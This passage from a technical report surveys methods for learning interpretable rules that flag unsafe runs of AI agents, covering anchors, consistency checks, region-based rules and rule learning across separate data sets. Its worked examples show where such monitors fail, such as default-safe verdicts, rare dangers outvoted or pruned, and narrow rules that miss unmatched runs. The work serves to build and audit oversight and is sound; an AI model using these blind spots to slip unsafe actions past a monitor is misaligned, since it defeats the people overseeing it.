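An anchor must have a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the rules that pass, the best anchor is the one with the highest coverage. With invented figures for a flagged run of the coding agent, the choice might look like this:

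| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | 82% | 10% |
| Administrator rights AND no user approval | 97% | 8% |
| Administrator rights AND no user approval AND web project | 99% | 2% |

The second rule is the anchor. The first is not precise enough, and the third applies to fewer runs than it needs to.

Precision here measures how often the rule agrees with the monitor, whereas so far it has meant how often flagged runs are really unsafe. If the monitor wrongly flags every web project, "web project" is an anchor with perfect precision for those false alarms.

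The result also depends on D. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues create variations by fixing the values specified in the rule and taking the rest of the row from a data set. This can produce combinations that never occur in practice, such as a run that uses administrator rights but issues no commands.

The search estimates precision from samples because testing every variation is impractical. Like separate-and-conquer learning, it adds one predicate at a time, but it keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step and draws more samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which analyses anchors for text, the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. Shorter rules usually, but not always, cover more cases.

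Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three data sets (incomes, re-arrests and loans), with three types of classifier for each. On new cases, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so a typical anchor doesn't apply to most cases. A monitor's user might most want an explanation for verdicts close to the classifier's decision boundary and verdicts for very rare classes, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that these may need long anchors that match hardly any other cases.

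Narrow rules can still be useful if readers know when they don't apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's verdicts on new cases or answer "I don't know". On the income data, students without an explanation made a prediction for 79.6% of cases and were right 54.8% of the time. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction for only 43.1% of cases but were always right. After a second anchor, they made a prediction for 62.3% of cases and were right 87.4% of the time.

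### Does the rule hold wherever it matches?

An anchor allows exceptions. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) uses a stricter standard called global consistency, which requires that no possible case matching the rule receives the other verdict. Possible cases include every combination of values, recorded or not. A weaker standard, data consistency, requires only that no recorded case is an exception. Suppose a bank has records of only three customers with ten open accounts, and it refused all three a loan. The rule "ten open accounts means refusal" is then data-consistent, but a fourth such customer might get the loan.

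Checking every combination of feature values quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. One data set that Geng and colleagues used has 34 features. If a rule fixes 10 of them, the other 24 can still vary, which gives about 16.8 million combinations even if each feature has only two values.

Geng and colleagues instead search for an exception directly. They use a program that looks for counterfactuals, which are small changes to a case that would reverse its verdict, and forbid it to make any change that would break the rule. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 50-year-old with 4 open accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000. The check of one candidate rule goes as follows:

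1. The candidate is: IF age is at most 50 AND there are at least 4 accounts, THEN refuse.
2. The search finds two variations that satisfy the rule but would get the loan. One has 5 accounts and an income of 900. The other has an income of 600 and debts of 2,000.
3. Both have an income above 500, so adding the condition "income is at most 500" excludes them both.
4. The search runs again on the longer rule. If it finds no further exception, the program accepts the rule.

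The team computed 10,000 explanations for a decision tree trained on Adult, a data set of US census records, and found that about 87.0% of the anchors were not globally consistent. They also tested a set-cover method, which looks for the fewest conditions that exclude every recorded case with the other verdict. About 97.4% of its rules failed, although the method checks them against the whole data set.

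A rule can fail this test and still be right in most cases. A single exception is enough to fail, even if it is a combination of values that no real person has, and anchors are designed to allow exceptions in 5% of the variations. The failure rates are still more likely to be too low than too high, because any exception the search finds is real, but it can miss others. The search that Geng and colleagues used was unreliable on their two more complex data sets. Their own greedy method accepts a rule only when the search finds no exception, yet it produced inconsistent rules in 1% of cases on one data set and 23% on the other. For some classifiers, an exact check is possible. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports formal checks of anchors for boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many small trees.

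How much an exception matters depends on the rule's verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", an exception is a run that the monitor would have passed. If the verdict is "safe" and somebody uses the rule to skip further checks, an exception may be an unsafe run that nobody looks at.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an anchor with exceptions can give an auditor no information about the verdicts on particular other runs. Suppose the auditor has an anchor with 95% precision and knows only that the monitor is a decision tree, perhaps a very deep one. The auditor then lists some other runs that match the anchor. Any pattern of verdicts on those runs is possible, because a deep tree can confine each exception to a tiny leaf and still have the same anchor. An anchor with 100% precision does rule something out,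 and so does an imperfect one if the auditor knows that the tree's depth is limited.

Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations, in their current form, are unsuitable for auditing high-risk systems unless the developer also guarantees that the classifier is simple or the explanations are stable. The proof matters less for everyday use, because a run drawn at random from those that match the anchor still has a 95% chance of getting the same verdict. That is enough for a rough forecast but not for certifying a particular run.

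### Rules for a region

An analyst can divide the data into regions, each covering some of the runs, and learn separate rules for each region. These rules can be much shorter than rules that cover all runs. Suppose that contacting an outside address is routine when the coding agent works on websites but unsafe when it works on a payment system. A single tree has to test for the type of project as well as for outside addresses. If each type of project has its own tree, the tree for the payment system may need only the test for outside addresses.

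Wang, Yan and Cao (2023) argue in *Interpretable Outlier Summarization* that the obvious method of clustering similar runs and then growing a tree for each cluster gives worse rules, because the clustering doesn't take the trees into account. For example, it might divide the agent's runs into short and long ones. Both groups would then contain website and payment runs, so both trees would still have to test for the type of project.

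Their method, L-STAIR, chooses the regions and the trees together. It was designed to summarise the output of outlier detectors, which flag unusual cases. For each case, it adds up two penalties:

Penalty = (tree's prediction − label)² + λ × (distance from the region's centre)²

The first term is 0 if the region's tree classifies the case correctly and 1 if it doesn't. The second term keeps each region compact, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compactness counts. The algorithm starts with a few ordinary clusters and grows a tree for each. It then assigns each case to the region where the case's penalty is lowest, removes empty regions, splits regions whose trees perform poorly, and grows the trees again. It repeats these steps until the trees together are accurate enough.

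To compare methods, Wang, Yan and Cao measured the total length of the rules, counting the attributes in each rule and adding them up. All methods had to reach an F1 score of about 0.8. CART grows one tree and prunes it, and STAIR grows one tree with an explicit preference for short rules. These are three of the ten data sets:

| Data set | Cases | CART | STAIR | L-STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 768 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
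| SpamBase | 4,601 | 1,043 | 1,017 | 150 |
| Cover | 286,048 | 4,869 | 4,657 | 402 |

Regions helped most where a single tree needed very long rules. The L-STAIR figures are the best of three attempts, which started with 2, 4 and 8 regions. On Pima, the smallest data set, starting with 8 regions gave a total length of 27, more than twice that of CART. This contradicts Wang, Yan and Cao's statement that L-STAIR beat the other methods whatever the starting number. They also argue against the two-step method of clustering first, but did not test it.

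A monitor built this way would have a further problem, because L-STAIR uses a case's label to decide which region it belongs to. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an unsafe run has a squared distance of 0.4 from the centre of region 1 and 0.9 from that of region 2. The tree for region 1 would call it safe, and the tree for region 2 would call it unsafe. The penalties are 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for region 1 and 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 for region 2, so the run goes to region 2, where it counts as correctly classified. A new unsafe run with the same features has no label yet, so a monitor that assigns runs to the nearest centre would put it in region 1 and miss it. Using labels to assign regions does no harm in a summary of existing verdicts, but an engineer who wants to monitor new runs would have to measure recall on runs that were not used to choose the regions.

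### One set of rules for everything

A global rule set isn't always harder to find than a local rule, even though it has to cover every case. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies how to choose a few features that largely determine a classifier's output. It cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about the data, a simple greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best choice for all cases together, while no such guarantee is possible for a single case.

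In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) used both global and local rules on the same problem. They simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots crossed paths in a square area, and labelled a run safe if no robots collided. The robots followed a hand-designed algorithm modelled on pedestrians, so the monitored system was not learned.

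The team compared two sets of predicates. The first described the robots' settings, such as the distance they tried to keep from obstacles. The second described how evenly the robots were spread out during the run, measured by persistent entropy, which is low when the robots bunch together. Low values tended to accompany collisions.

The team used Skope Rules to generate the global rules. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) describes how this program trains a random forest, a large collection of varied decision trees, and then extracts a diverse set of rules from the trees. Skope Rules produced 8 rules from the settings, with an accuracy of 83.6%, and 20 from the entropy measures, with an accuracy of 84.6%.

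For the local rules, the team trained another classifier and adjusted it to limit how often it wrongly called a run safe (a later section explains such bounds). They then computed anchors for runs just inside the boundary of the classifier's safe region. This gave 5 anchors for the settings and 2 for the entropy measures. The two entropy anchors were single thresholds on the mean and the median, and their values depended on which of two methods the team used to adjust the classifier.

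The positive class in the published error rates is "safe", so the false-positive rates of 27.5% for the 8 rules and 18.7% for the 20 rules are the shares of runs with collisions that the rules classified as safe, not false-alarm rates. The "coverage" reported for the anchors is likewise the share of safe runs that they matched. The table converts all the figures to those for a monitor that flags any run matching no "safe" rule.

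| Rules | Predicates | Number of rules | Recall for collisions | Collisions passed as safe | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skope Rules | settings | 8 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 8.0% |
| Skope Rules | entropy | 20 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 12.9% |
| Anchors | settings | 5 | 71% | 29% | 27% |
| Anchors, thresholds of 2.68 | entropy | 2 | 91% | 9% | 31% |
| Anchors, thresholds of 2.66 and 2.65 | entropy | 2 | 74% | 26% | 0% |

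The last two rows differ only in their thresholds, so they show the trade-off between scope and precision most clearly. The narrower rules matched 9% of the collisions but left 31% of the safe runs unmatched. Lowering the thresholds by 0.02 and 0.03 made the rules match every safe run, but also 26% of the collisions. Which set is better depends on how harmful a collision is compared with an unnecessary alarm.

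The comparison between 8 and 20 rules is less informative about scope. Toscano-Duran and colleagues suggest that the larger set captures more complex relationships, but the two sets also use different predicates, so the number of rules may not be the cause. The 8 rules use the robots' settings, which are known before the robots move, so they could give a warning before the run. The 20 rules use entropy measures that summarise a complete run, so as they stand, they can serve only for an audit.

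The study also shows why a local rule needs testing against real outcomes. The narrower entropy anchors matched none of the runs that the classifier labelled unsafe, so they made no errors by the classifier's standard. But they matched 9% of the runs in which robots collided.

### Combining local rules

The first difficulty in using many local rules together as a monitor is that some cases match none of them. Ribeiro and colleagues selected anchors one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most cases not yet covered. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the cases in their example. A monitor built from them would give the other half its default verdict.

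The unmatched cases may include nearly all the unsafe ones. Suppose each anchor for "safe" adds at least 40 runs and the best anchor for "unsafe" adds 30. A selection limited to ten anchors may then contain no rule for "unsafe". Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) report in *CFIRE* that, for many of the classifiers they tested, some classes had no anchor when the limit was too low.

Their own method builds a global rule set from local explanations. The rules are meant to match every recorded case that the classifier puts in a given class, and no others. The method finds groups of features that often matter together, draws the smallest possible box around cases with the same verdict, and selects a small number of boxes that cover as many cases as possible. The boxes never extend beyond the recorded cases. This avoids unsupported claims, but it could be dangerous in a monitor whose default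 verdict is "safe". If the recorded unsafe runs deleted between 12 and 90 files, a run that deletes 91 files matches no rule.

A set of rules can also have lower precision than each rule in it. Suppose four rules each match 20 runs, of which 19 are unsafe, a precision of 95%. If all four match the same 19 unsafe runs but each matches a different safe run, together they flag 19 unsafe runs and 4 safe ones, a precision of 83%. Rules with different verdicts can also match the same run. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely among anchors, and recommend alerting the user when one occurs.

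A rule from one region can be much less precise elsewhere. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs in the example log concern the payment system. Among them, "contacts an outside address" matches 20 runs, of which 19 are unsafe. Among the other 800 runs, it matches 300, of which only 6 are unsafe. The rule's precision is 95% in its own region and 8% on the whole log. Adding the condition "works on the payment system" restores the 95%, but an engineer would have to test the rule on all 1,000 runs to know that it needs a condition. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) includes such a check in its method for explaining language models that act as judges. The method collects a local rule for each verdict and verifies the rules as it combines them into a global explanation.

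## Rules learned from separate parts of the data

Often no one has all the runs, so no one can test a rule on all of them. Two companies may use the same coding agent but refuse to show each other their traces. Hall, Chawla and colleagues (2000), in *Learning Rules from Distributed Data*, give the example of competing organisations that each hold records of telephone fraud and would like rules based on the combined records, but do not want to share their own. In other cases one owner has all the data, but the data do not fit in one computer's memory.

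A common response to both problems is to learn rules on each part of the data and then combine them. The boundaries between the parts are imposed on the engineer, who has to infer how a rule would behave on all the data from its results on the parts. By contrast, an analyst who divides a log into regions chooses the boundaries and can still check every rule on every run.

### A rule that is good on the whole is good on some part

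This inference is possible because, for certain measures of quality, a rule that is satisfactory on the whole data set must also be satisfactory on at least one of its parts. Provost and Hennessy called this the invariant-partitioning property and described it in *Distributed Machine Learning* (1994) and *Scaling up* (1996).

The proof for precision is short. Suppose the log has k parts and every run belongs to exactly one of them. In part i, the rule matches nᵢ runs, of which uᵢ are unsafe, so its precision there is Pᵢ = uᵢ / nᵢ. Its precision on the whole log is:

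P = (u₁ + … + u_k) / (n₁ + … + n_k) = (n₁P₁ + … + n_kP_k) / (n₁ + … + n_k)

This is a weighted average of the precisions in the parts, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If P is at least 80%, at least one part must have a precision that high. A part in which the rule matches nothing has no precision, but its weight is zero. The same argument works for rule coverage, weighted by the number of runs in each part, and for recall, weighted by the number of unsafe runs. Learners can therefore ignore any rule that is below the required minimum in every part, because it would also be below it on the whole data.

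Some common scores lack the property because they include a correction for small numbers. Hall and colleagues score a rule by (u − 0.5) / (u + ρs), where u and s are the numbers of unsafe and safe runs it matches and ρ is the ratio of unsafe to safe runs in the training data. They state that the property holds for this score, but it can fail. Suppose a rule matches one unsafe run and no safe runs in each of two parts. It scores 0.5 in each part and 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 on the whole, so with a threshold of 0.7 it fails in both parts and passes on the whole. This happens because the formula subtracts 0.5 in each part but only once on the whole. Subtracting 0.5 / k in each of k parts restores the property, provided that every part uses the same ρ. The Laplace estimate, (u + 1) / (n + 2) with n = u + s, has the same problem, and using (u + 1/k) / (n + 2/k) in each part fixes it.

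Requiring a minimum number of runs per rule causes a larger loss. In a log of 10,000 runs with 30 disabled backups, a learner that requires 5 runs per rule can learn that disabling a backup is unsafe. If the log is split evenly among ten companies, each has 1,000 runs and only 3 disabled backups, so none of them can learn the rule. Setting the minimum as a share of the log, 5 runs in 10,000, would let every company learn it. But that share is half a run in a log of 1,000, so every company would also accept rules based on a single run.

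### When a rule has to meet two requirements

The property can fail when a rule has to meet two requirements at once. Suppose the example log of 1,000 runs is split in half, and a rule needs at least 80% precision and at least 5% rule coverage.

| Data | Runs | Runs matched | Unsafe runs matched | Precision | Rule coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 500 | 50 | 39 | 78% | 10% | fails on precision |
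| Half B | 500 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2% | fails on coverage |
| Whole log | 1,000 | 60 | 49 | 82% | 6% | passes |

The rule fails in both halves but passes on the whole data. The property still holds for each requirement separately, since the rule has enough coverage in half A and enough precision in half B, but no single half has to meet both. If each company shares only the rules that pass its own test, the monitor won't include this rule. It will then give up to 49 unsafe runs the default verdict "safe", even though both companies tested the rule correctly.

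An engineer can prevent this by using only one requirement to select candidates in the parts, then applying both requirements to the combined counts. If the companies select on precision alone, the rule becomes a candidate in half B and meets both requirements on the combined counts. However, this produces a long list of candidates, because any combination of predicates that matches a single unsafe run and nothing else has a precision of 100%. Selecting on rule coverage alone also works, but it lets through every common and harmless action.

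The property also works in only one direction, since a rule that is good in one part can be bad on the whole, like the earlier rule for the payment system. Suppose a rule matches 20 runs in one half, 19 of them unsafe, and 80 runs in the other half, 8 of them unsafe. Its precision is 95% in the first half, 10% in the second, and 27% overall. A company that saw only the first half would have good evidence for a rule that raises nine false alarms for every correct one in the second half. A rule that passes the test in one part is therefore only a candidate, and someone still has to count its matches in the other parts.

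### Learners that check each other's rules

Provost and Hennessy's learners cooperate to do this counting. Hall, Chawla and Bowyer (1998), in *Combining Decision Trees Learned in Parallel*, summarise the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Each learner searches for rules in its own part of the data.
2. When it finds a satisfactory rule, it sends the rule to the other learners.
3. The other learners test the rule on their own data.
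4. The learners keep the rule if it is satisfactory on all the data together.

The fourth step removes rules like the one with a precision of 27%. The invariant-partitioning property ensures that the second step lets through every rule that would have passed on the full data. Provost and Hennessy proved that the rules kept this way include every rule a single learner would generate from the full data. Stahl and Bramer, in *Scaling Up Classification Rule Induction Through Parallel Processing*, contrast this design with independent learning, in which the learners do not communicate until their results are combined.

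Provost and Hennessy tested the method on more than a million examples. According to Hall and colleagues, the combined set contained all the rules a single learner found, plus some others, and accuracy did not fall when the data were split into up to four parts.

Hall and colleagues delete a rule only after testing it on every part of the data. Dropping it as soon as its score fell below the threshold would save some work, but the result would then depend on the order of testing. Suppose the required precision is 80% and the rule from the table was learned from half B. Its precision is 78% on half A but 82% on the whole data, so a learner that used only the figure from half A would discard a rule that meets the requirement.

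### Good rules that no learner finds

The guarantee depends on how thoroughly the learners search. A greedy algorithm looks at only a few of the possible rules, so it may never try one that meets the requirements in one part of the data. Hall and colleagues show this with six examples, each with two measurements (here called x and y) and one of two classes (here called "safe" and "unsafe").

| Run | x | y | Label | Part |
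|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | safe | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | safe | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | safe | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | unsafe | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2 | unsafe | 2 |
| F | 6 | 1 | unsafe | 2 |

A tree grown on all six runs gives two rules for unsafe runs: "x is above 4", and "x is at most 4 and y is above 3". In part 1, a single test separates the labels, so the tree's rule for unsafe runs is either "x is at most 2" or "y is above 3". In part 2, the rule is "x is above 1". Neither part produces either of the rules from the full data.

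Both of those rules would have passed a local test. In part 2, "x is above 4" matches E and F, which are both unsafe. But "x is above 1" separates the three runs equally well, and the learner had no data between 1 and 5 to distinguish the two thresholds.

The monitor can miss every unsafe run. If the learner in part 1 chooses "x is at most 2", the rule matches A and D in the full data, a precision of 50%. The rule from part 2 matches five runs, three of them unsafe, a precision of 60%. With a precision threshold of 80%, the learners discard both rules, and the monitor misses all three unsafe runs. If the learner in part 1 chooses "y is above 3" instead, the monitor catches D but misses the other two.

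Hall and colleagues tried adding conditions to rules that nearly pass, so that they would pass. For example, "y is at most 3" predicts "safe" correctly in part 1, but in the whole data set it also matches E and F. Adding "x is below 5" excludes both. In general, the learner takes a rule learned from another part, if it scores within 5% of the threshold, grows a small tree on the local cases the rule matches, and adds the tests from the best branch to the rule. This is an early form of repair from counterexamples. On 768 diabetes records split into two parts, the method raised accuracy from 73.38% to 73.77%, a difference of about three records.

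Hall and colleagues also used these records to test how accuracy depends on the number of parts. A tree trained on the undivided data was right 73.9% of the time and gave 23.8 rules on average. They then divided the training data into 2 to 12 parts, learned rules from each part, tested them on the others and combined those that passed. Accuracy generally fell as the number of parts grew, and it varied more between rounds of the experiment. With 12 parts, each part had only about 58 records.

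Nobody needs to divide a data set this small. Provost and Hennessy found no loss of accuracy with much larger data, which suggests that the size of each part matters more than the number of parts. Hall and colleagues still expect accuracy to fall with large data sets if they are divided into enough parts. They also point out that nobody can measure the loss when the data are too large for a single learner, because there is no result from the full data to compare with.

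Accuracy probably understates the problem for a monitor. When two rules with different verdicts matched the same cases, the team deleted the weaker rule and assigned any cases left without a rule to the more common class. The combined sets had far fewer rules than the tree trained on undivided data. If unsafe runs are rare, the more common class is "safe", so every deleted rule for unsafe behaviour can widen the coverage gap while barely changing accuracy.

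### When the parts differ

The six-run example fails partly because the two parts contain different kinds of runs. In *On the Tractability of Rule Discovery from Distributed Data*, Scholz (2005) examined how much such differences matter when each site reports a fixed number of its best rules. The analysis applies to any rule score that rises with both coverage and precision.

If all the sites draw their runs from the same distribution, a rule's score at one site differs from its score on the whole data set only by chance, and the probability of a large difference shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows. But if the distributions differ even slightly, the best rules at each site and the best rules on the whole data set can be completely different. Scholz proved that these lists of best rules can have so little in common that no case matches rules from more than one of them, and collecting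 more data does not prevent this.

A small difference can have this effect. In an invented example, two companies compare three rules. Every rule matches 1,000 runs at each company, and each company reports only its best rule.

| Rule | Unsafe runs matched at company 1 | Unsafe runs matched at company 2 | Total | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 902 | 897 | 1,799 | 89.95% |
| Q | 897 | 902 | 1,799 | 89.95% |
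| R | 901 | 901 | 1,802 | 90.10% |

Company 1 reports P and company 2 reports Q, so neither reports R, the best rule overall. This is consistent with the invariant-partitioning property, because R would pass a threshold of 90% at both companies. The companies miss R because they report a fixed number of rules instead of every rule above a threshold. Companies that want to share rules should therefore agree on a threshold, even though they can't predict how many rules will pass it.

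Choosing P instead of R costs almost nothing here, and Scholz also derived a limit on how far a local score can mislead. One of the scores is a rule's coverage multiplied by its lift in precision, meaning its precision minus the share of unsafe runs in the data. Suppose that this share is the same everywhere, that the rule's coverage at a site differs from its coverage on the whole by at most a factor of γ, and that its precision differs by at most ε. If the rule has coverage c and score q at the site, then:

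(q − εc) / γ ≤ score on the whole ≤ γ(q + εc)

For example, suppose a rule covers 6% of a site's runs with a precision of 82%, and 12% of all runs are unsafe. Its local score is 0.06 × (0.82 − 0.12) = 0.042. If γ is 1.1 and ε is 0.05, its score on the whole dataset is between 0.035 and 0.050. The site can safely prefer this rule to any rule whose upper limit is below 0.035.

A site can't work out γ and ε from its own data, because they describe how it differs from the others. Scholz suggests estimating them from background knowledge or from the answers to earlier queries. But finding the rules that perform differently at one site than on the combined data is at least as hard as learning how the labels depend on the measurements across all sites. Provost and Hennessy's learners don't need these estimates, because they ask the other sites to count a rule's matches.

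### Joining rules from different parts

Counting matches shows which local rules work on the whole, but the engineer still has to combine them. Suppose one company's rule flags runs that change access permissions and another's flags runs that open a network port. With invented figures for the example log, which has 120 unsafe runs, the choice looks like this:

| Monitor flags runs that | Runs flagged | Unsafe runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
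|---|---|---|---|---|
| change permissions | 200 | 70 | 35% | 58% |
| open a port | 150 | 60 | 40% | 50% |
| change permissions OR open a port | 300 | 85 | 28% | 71% |
| change permissions AND open a port | 50 | 45 | 90% | 38% |

Joining rules with OR widens their coverage, so recall is at least as high as the better rule's. Joining them with AND narrows their coverage, so recall is no higher than the worse rule's. AND often raises precision, as it does here, but can lower it if the runs that match both rules are mostly safe.

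*LR-XFL* (Zhang and Yu, 2023) chooses between the two automatically. It is designed for federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train a shared neural network by exchanging model updates instead of data. Each client also extracts rules from its own copy of the network and sends them to a central server, which has to combine them without seeing the clients' data.

The choice between AND and OR depends on whether the features in the rules can occur together. Suppose one client learns that animals with beaks are birds and another learns that animals with wings are birds. An animal can have both features, so Zhang and Yu join the rules with AND. With OR, anything with wings would count as a bird. Rules that classify the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as odd numbers need OR, because an image shows only one digit and AND would match nothing.

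Each client estimates compatibility from its own rules by counting which features appear together. One measure, diagonality, is high when features tend to appear alone. Another, exclusivity, is high when rules tend to require one feature and the absence of others, as in "3 and not 5". The client votes for OR if either measure exceeds a set threshold, and for AND otherwise. The server adopts the majority's choice and searches for the combination of rules that is most accurate on its own validation data. Zhang and Yu report that the resulting rules were 5.81% more accurate than those of the most relevant earlier method.

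The reasoning behind this choice is less suitable for a monitor, because two predicates can be compatible even when each is a sign of danger by itself. An agent can disable a backup and leak a password in the same run, but a monitor that requires both will miss every run in which it does only one. The search can also leave out a rule for a danger that only one client has seen. If the server's validation data contain no example of that danger, including the client's rule can't improve the measured accuracy, so the search has no basis for selecting it.

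A vote is a compromise between OR and AND. *Distributed Data Mining* (Aounallah and Mineau, 2007) keeps the rules from every part and lets them vote, weighting each vote by a measure of confidence in the rule. It reports excellent predictions and argues that nothing more elaborate is necessary. Because the method can keep rules that disagree, it avoids the deletions that shrank Hall and colleagues' rule sets. The main risk for a monitor is again that, when only one party knows of a danger, the other parties' rules may outvote the one rule that detects it.

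Another approach looks for a rule on which the local models agree. In *When Decisions Are Blocked*, Zielosko, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2026) take a set of decision trees, such as one from each site, and search for the rule that holds in the most trees. Each rule excludes a verdict, for example: IF the run uses administrator rights AND the user did not approve the command, THEN not "safe". They count a rule as holding in a tree if its conditions include all those on some path that ends in a verdict other than the excluded one. If one site's tree marks every run with administrator rights as unsafe and another's marks every run without approval as unsafe, the example rule holds in both.

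In this example, the rule gains agreement by adding conditions, which narrows its coverage, as AND does. A rule that holds in twenty trees may need so many conditions that hardly any run satisfies them. Zielosko and colleagues found a fast algorithm for choosing among rules that correspond to complete paths in the trees. They proved that the problem is NP-hard when the rule may combine any conditions, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. For that version, they use an approximate search.

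### Deciding which parts to learn from

Instead of combining rules, a learner can combine those parts of the data that are consistent with one another and then learn a single set of rules from them. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, took this approach to learn what makes traffic on an airport's runways unsafe. The aircraft were not learned systems, so the study is evidence only about how to learn such rules. Neural models converted incident reports and pictures of routine traffic into facts such as "aircraft 1 is landing on this runway". The conversion introduces errors, and World2Rules uses consistency checks to remove them:

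1. Pair one incident report with one routine scene, and search for rules that match the incident and not the routine scene. Discard the pair if there are none.
2. Add the remaining pairs to a common pool one at a time, and learn the rules again from scratch after each addition. Keep a pair only if some set of rules classifies every example in the pool correctly. If none does, remove examples from the new pair until one does, or discard the pair.
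3. If this discards too many pairs, try again with the pairs in a different order.
4. Delete any rule that matches fewer than 20% as many incidents as the rule that matches the most.

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer prove that the rules are complete before the fourth step, meaning that they match every incident in the pool and none of the routine examples. The proof is simple because the procedure admits only examples for which such rules exist. It does not cover the discarded incidents. Some of these may be conversion errors, but others may be real dangers that the available predicates cannot distinguish from routine traffic. Since later pairs must agree with earlier ones, the order of the pairs can also determine which dangers stay in the pool.

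After the fourth step, the rules may no longer match every incident, even in the pool. If the most productive rule matches 60 incidents, for example, the procedure deletes any rule that matches fewer than 12, and the monitor may then miss incidents that only a deleted rule matched. As with pruned trees, the monitor is most likely to miss rare dangers. Removing a rule can't cause a new false alarm, so the remaining rules still match none of the routine examples.

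The test set contained 44 unsafe and 44 safe examples from 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real. With 10 incident reports, the learned rules caught 16 of the unsafe examples, a recall of 36.4%. With 300 reports, they caught 39 (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Learning from all 300 reports at once, without the consistency checks, gave an F1 score of 50.8%, compared with 94.0% for the full method. Since precision was perfect or nearly so, the lower score implies a recall of about a third. Conversion errors can therefore reduce recall more than losing some reports does.

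To check their labels, the team had written rules by hand with the same 13 predicates. These rules classified the whole test set correctly, so the predicates were sufficient to cover the five examples that the learned rules missed. The learned rules may have missed them because the relevant incidents were absent from the reports, discarded as inconsistent, or lost when the procedure deleted small rules.

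### Proposing rules locally and counting everywhere

In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) separate the search for rules from the decision to accept them. They studied 757,932 packets of internet traffic recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. Their rules describe events that occur close together in time, for example that a packet with one kind of header precedes a packet with another kind by at most four seconds. They score a rule by its coverage, the share of target events it accounts for. Coverage corresponds to recall in this report, with target events in place of unsafe runs.

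The procedure has three rounds:

1. **Mine.** Each receiver searches its own recording for rules whose recall reaches a local threshold. It sends a description of each rule to a central computer, along with the number of target events it has and the number that the rule accounts for.
2. **Merge.** The central computer collects all the proposed rules without rejecting any.
3. **Confirm.** It sends every rule to every receiver, including those that did not propose it. Each receiver counts the rule's matches in its own recording, and the central computer adds up the counts and keeps the rules that reach a global threshold.

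The justification is the same as for precision. If receiver i has sᵢ target events and the rule has a recall of Rᵢ there, its recall on the whole is:

R = (s₁R₁ + … + s_kR_k) / (s₁ + … + s_k) ≤ the highest Rᵢ

If the local threshold is no higher than the global one, any rule that meets the global threshold also meets the local one at one or more receivers. The counts in the third round then give that rule's exact recall.

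Rejecting rules in the second round would be a mistake, because some counts may be missing. Kekatos and colleagues give an example with two receivers that have equal numbers of target events, and recall thresholds of 50% locally and 75% globally. One receiver proposes a rule with 60% recall. The rule has 100% recall at the other receiver, but the search program there crashed, so that figure was never reported. The rule's recall across both receivers is 80%, but the central computer has only the 60% figure and would reject the rule. The search crashed on 7 of the 21 recordings. The third round can still count a rule's matches where the search failed, but it can't recover a rule that no receiver proposed.

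The procedure also reduces communication. With seven candidate rules per receiver, it exchanged 21,378 bytes, compared with about 35.4 million for sending all the recordings to one place.

Sending the recordings would also have given wrong answers, because every receiver's clock started at zero. In a merged recording, a packet captured on one continent can seem to arrive two seconds after a packet captured on another, although the two have nothing to do with each other. Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect by merging the recordings as they were, and then again after shifting the clocks so that no two recordings overlapped:

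| Rule | Recall at single receivers | Weighted average | Merged as recorded | Merged after shifting clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medium-sized payload → no fragment header | 89.7–98.5% | 95.04% | 99.70% | 95.04% |
| Destination-options header → routing header | 2.6–22.0% | 11.64% | 91.59% | 11.64% |
| Routing header → fragment header | 4.0–25.2% | 16.58% | 95.50% | 16.58% |

Merging raised the recall of the rule in the middle row by 79.9 percentage points. The rule in the top row changed much less, because it mostly describes features of a single packet, which the clocks don't affect. The identity also provides a simple check for this error, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A merged recall of 91.59% is impossible if no receiver has a recall above 22%, so an engineer who sees such a result should suspect false matches in the merged data.

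Logs from coding agents could have the same problem. Suppose a rule flags any run that reads a credentials file and sends data to an outside address within the next 10 steps. If an engineer merges two companies' logs by step number without keeping track of which run each step came from, the rule can match a file read at one company with data sent at the other. The rule will then seem to account for far more leaks than it does, and it will raise false alarms about steps from different runs. Kekatos and colleagues found such false alarms in labelled data from an industrial network. When they reset each source computer's clock to zero and merged the records, the number of false alarms rose by a factor of 1.13.

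They also tested whether a single receiver has enough data to simplify a rule. Some rules include a time window but work just as well when they examine one packet at a time, which takes fewer computing resources. Decisions about whether to remove the window remained correct on held-out data when they were based on several receivers together, but not when they were based on one. At one receiver, the measured benefit of a window changed by up to 28.3 percentage points between the first and second halves of the recording, and two rules would have lost windows they needed.

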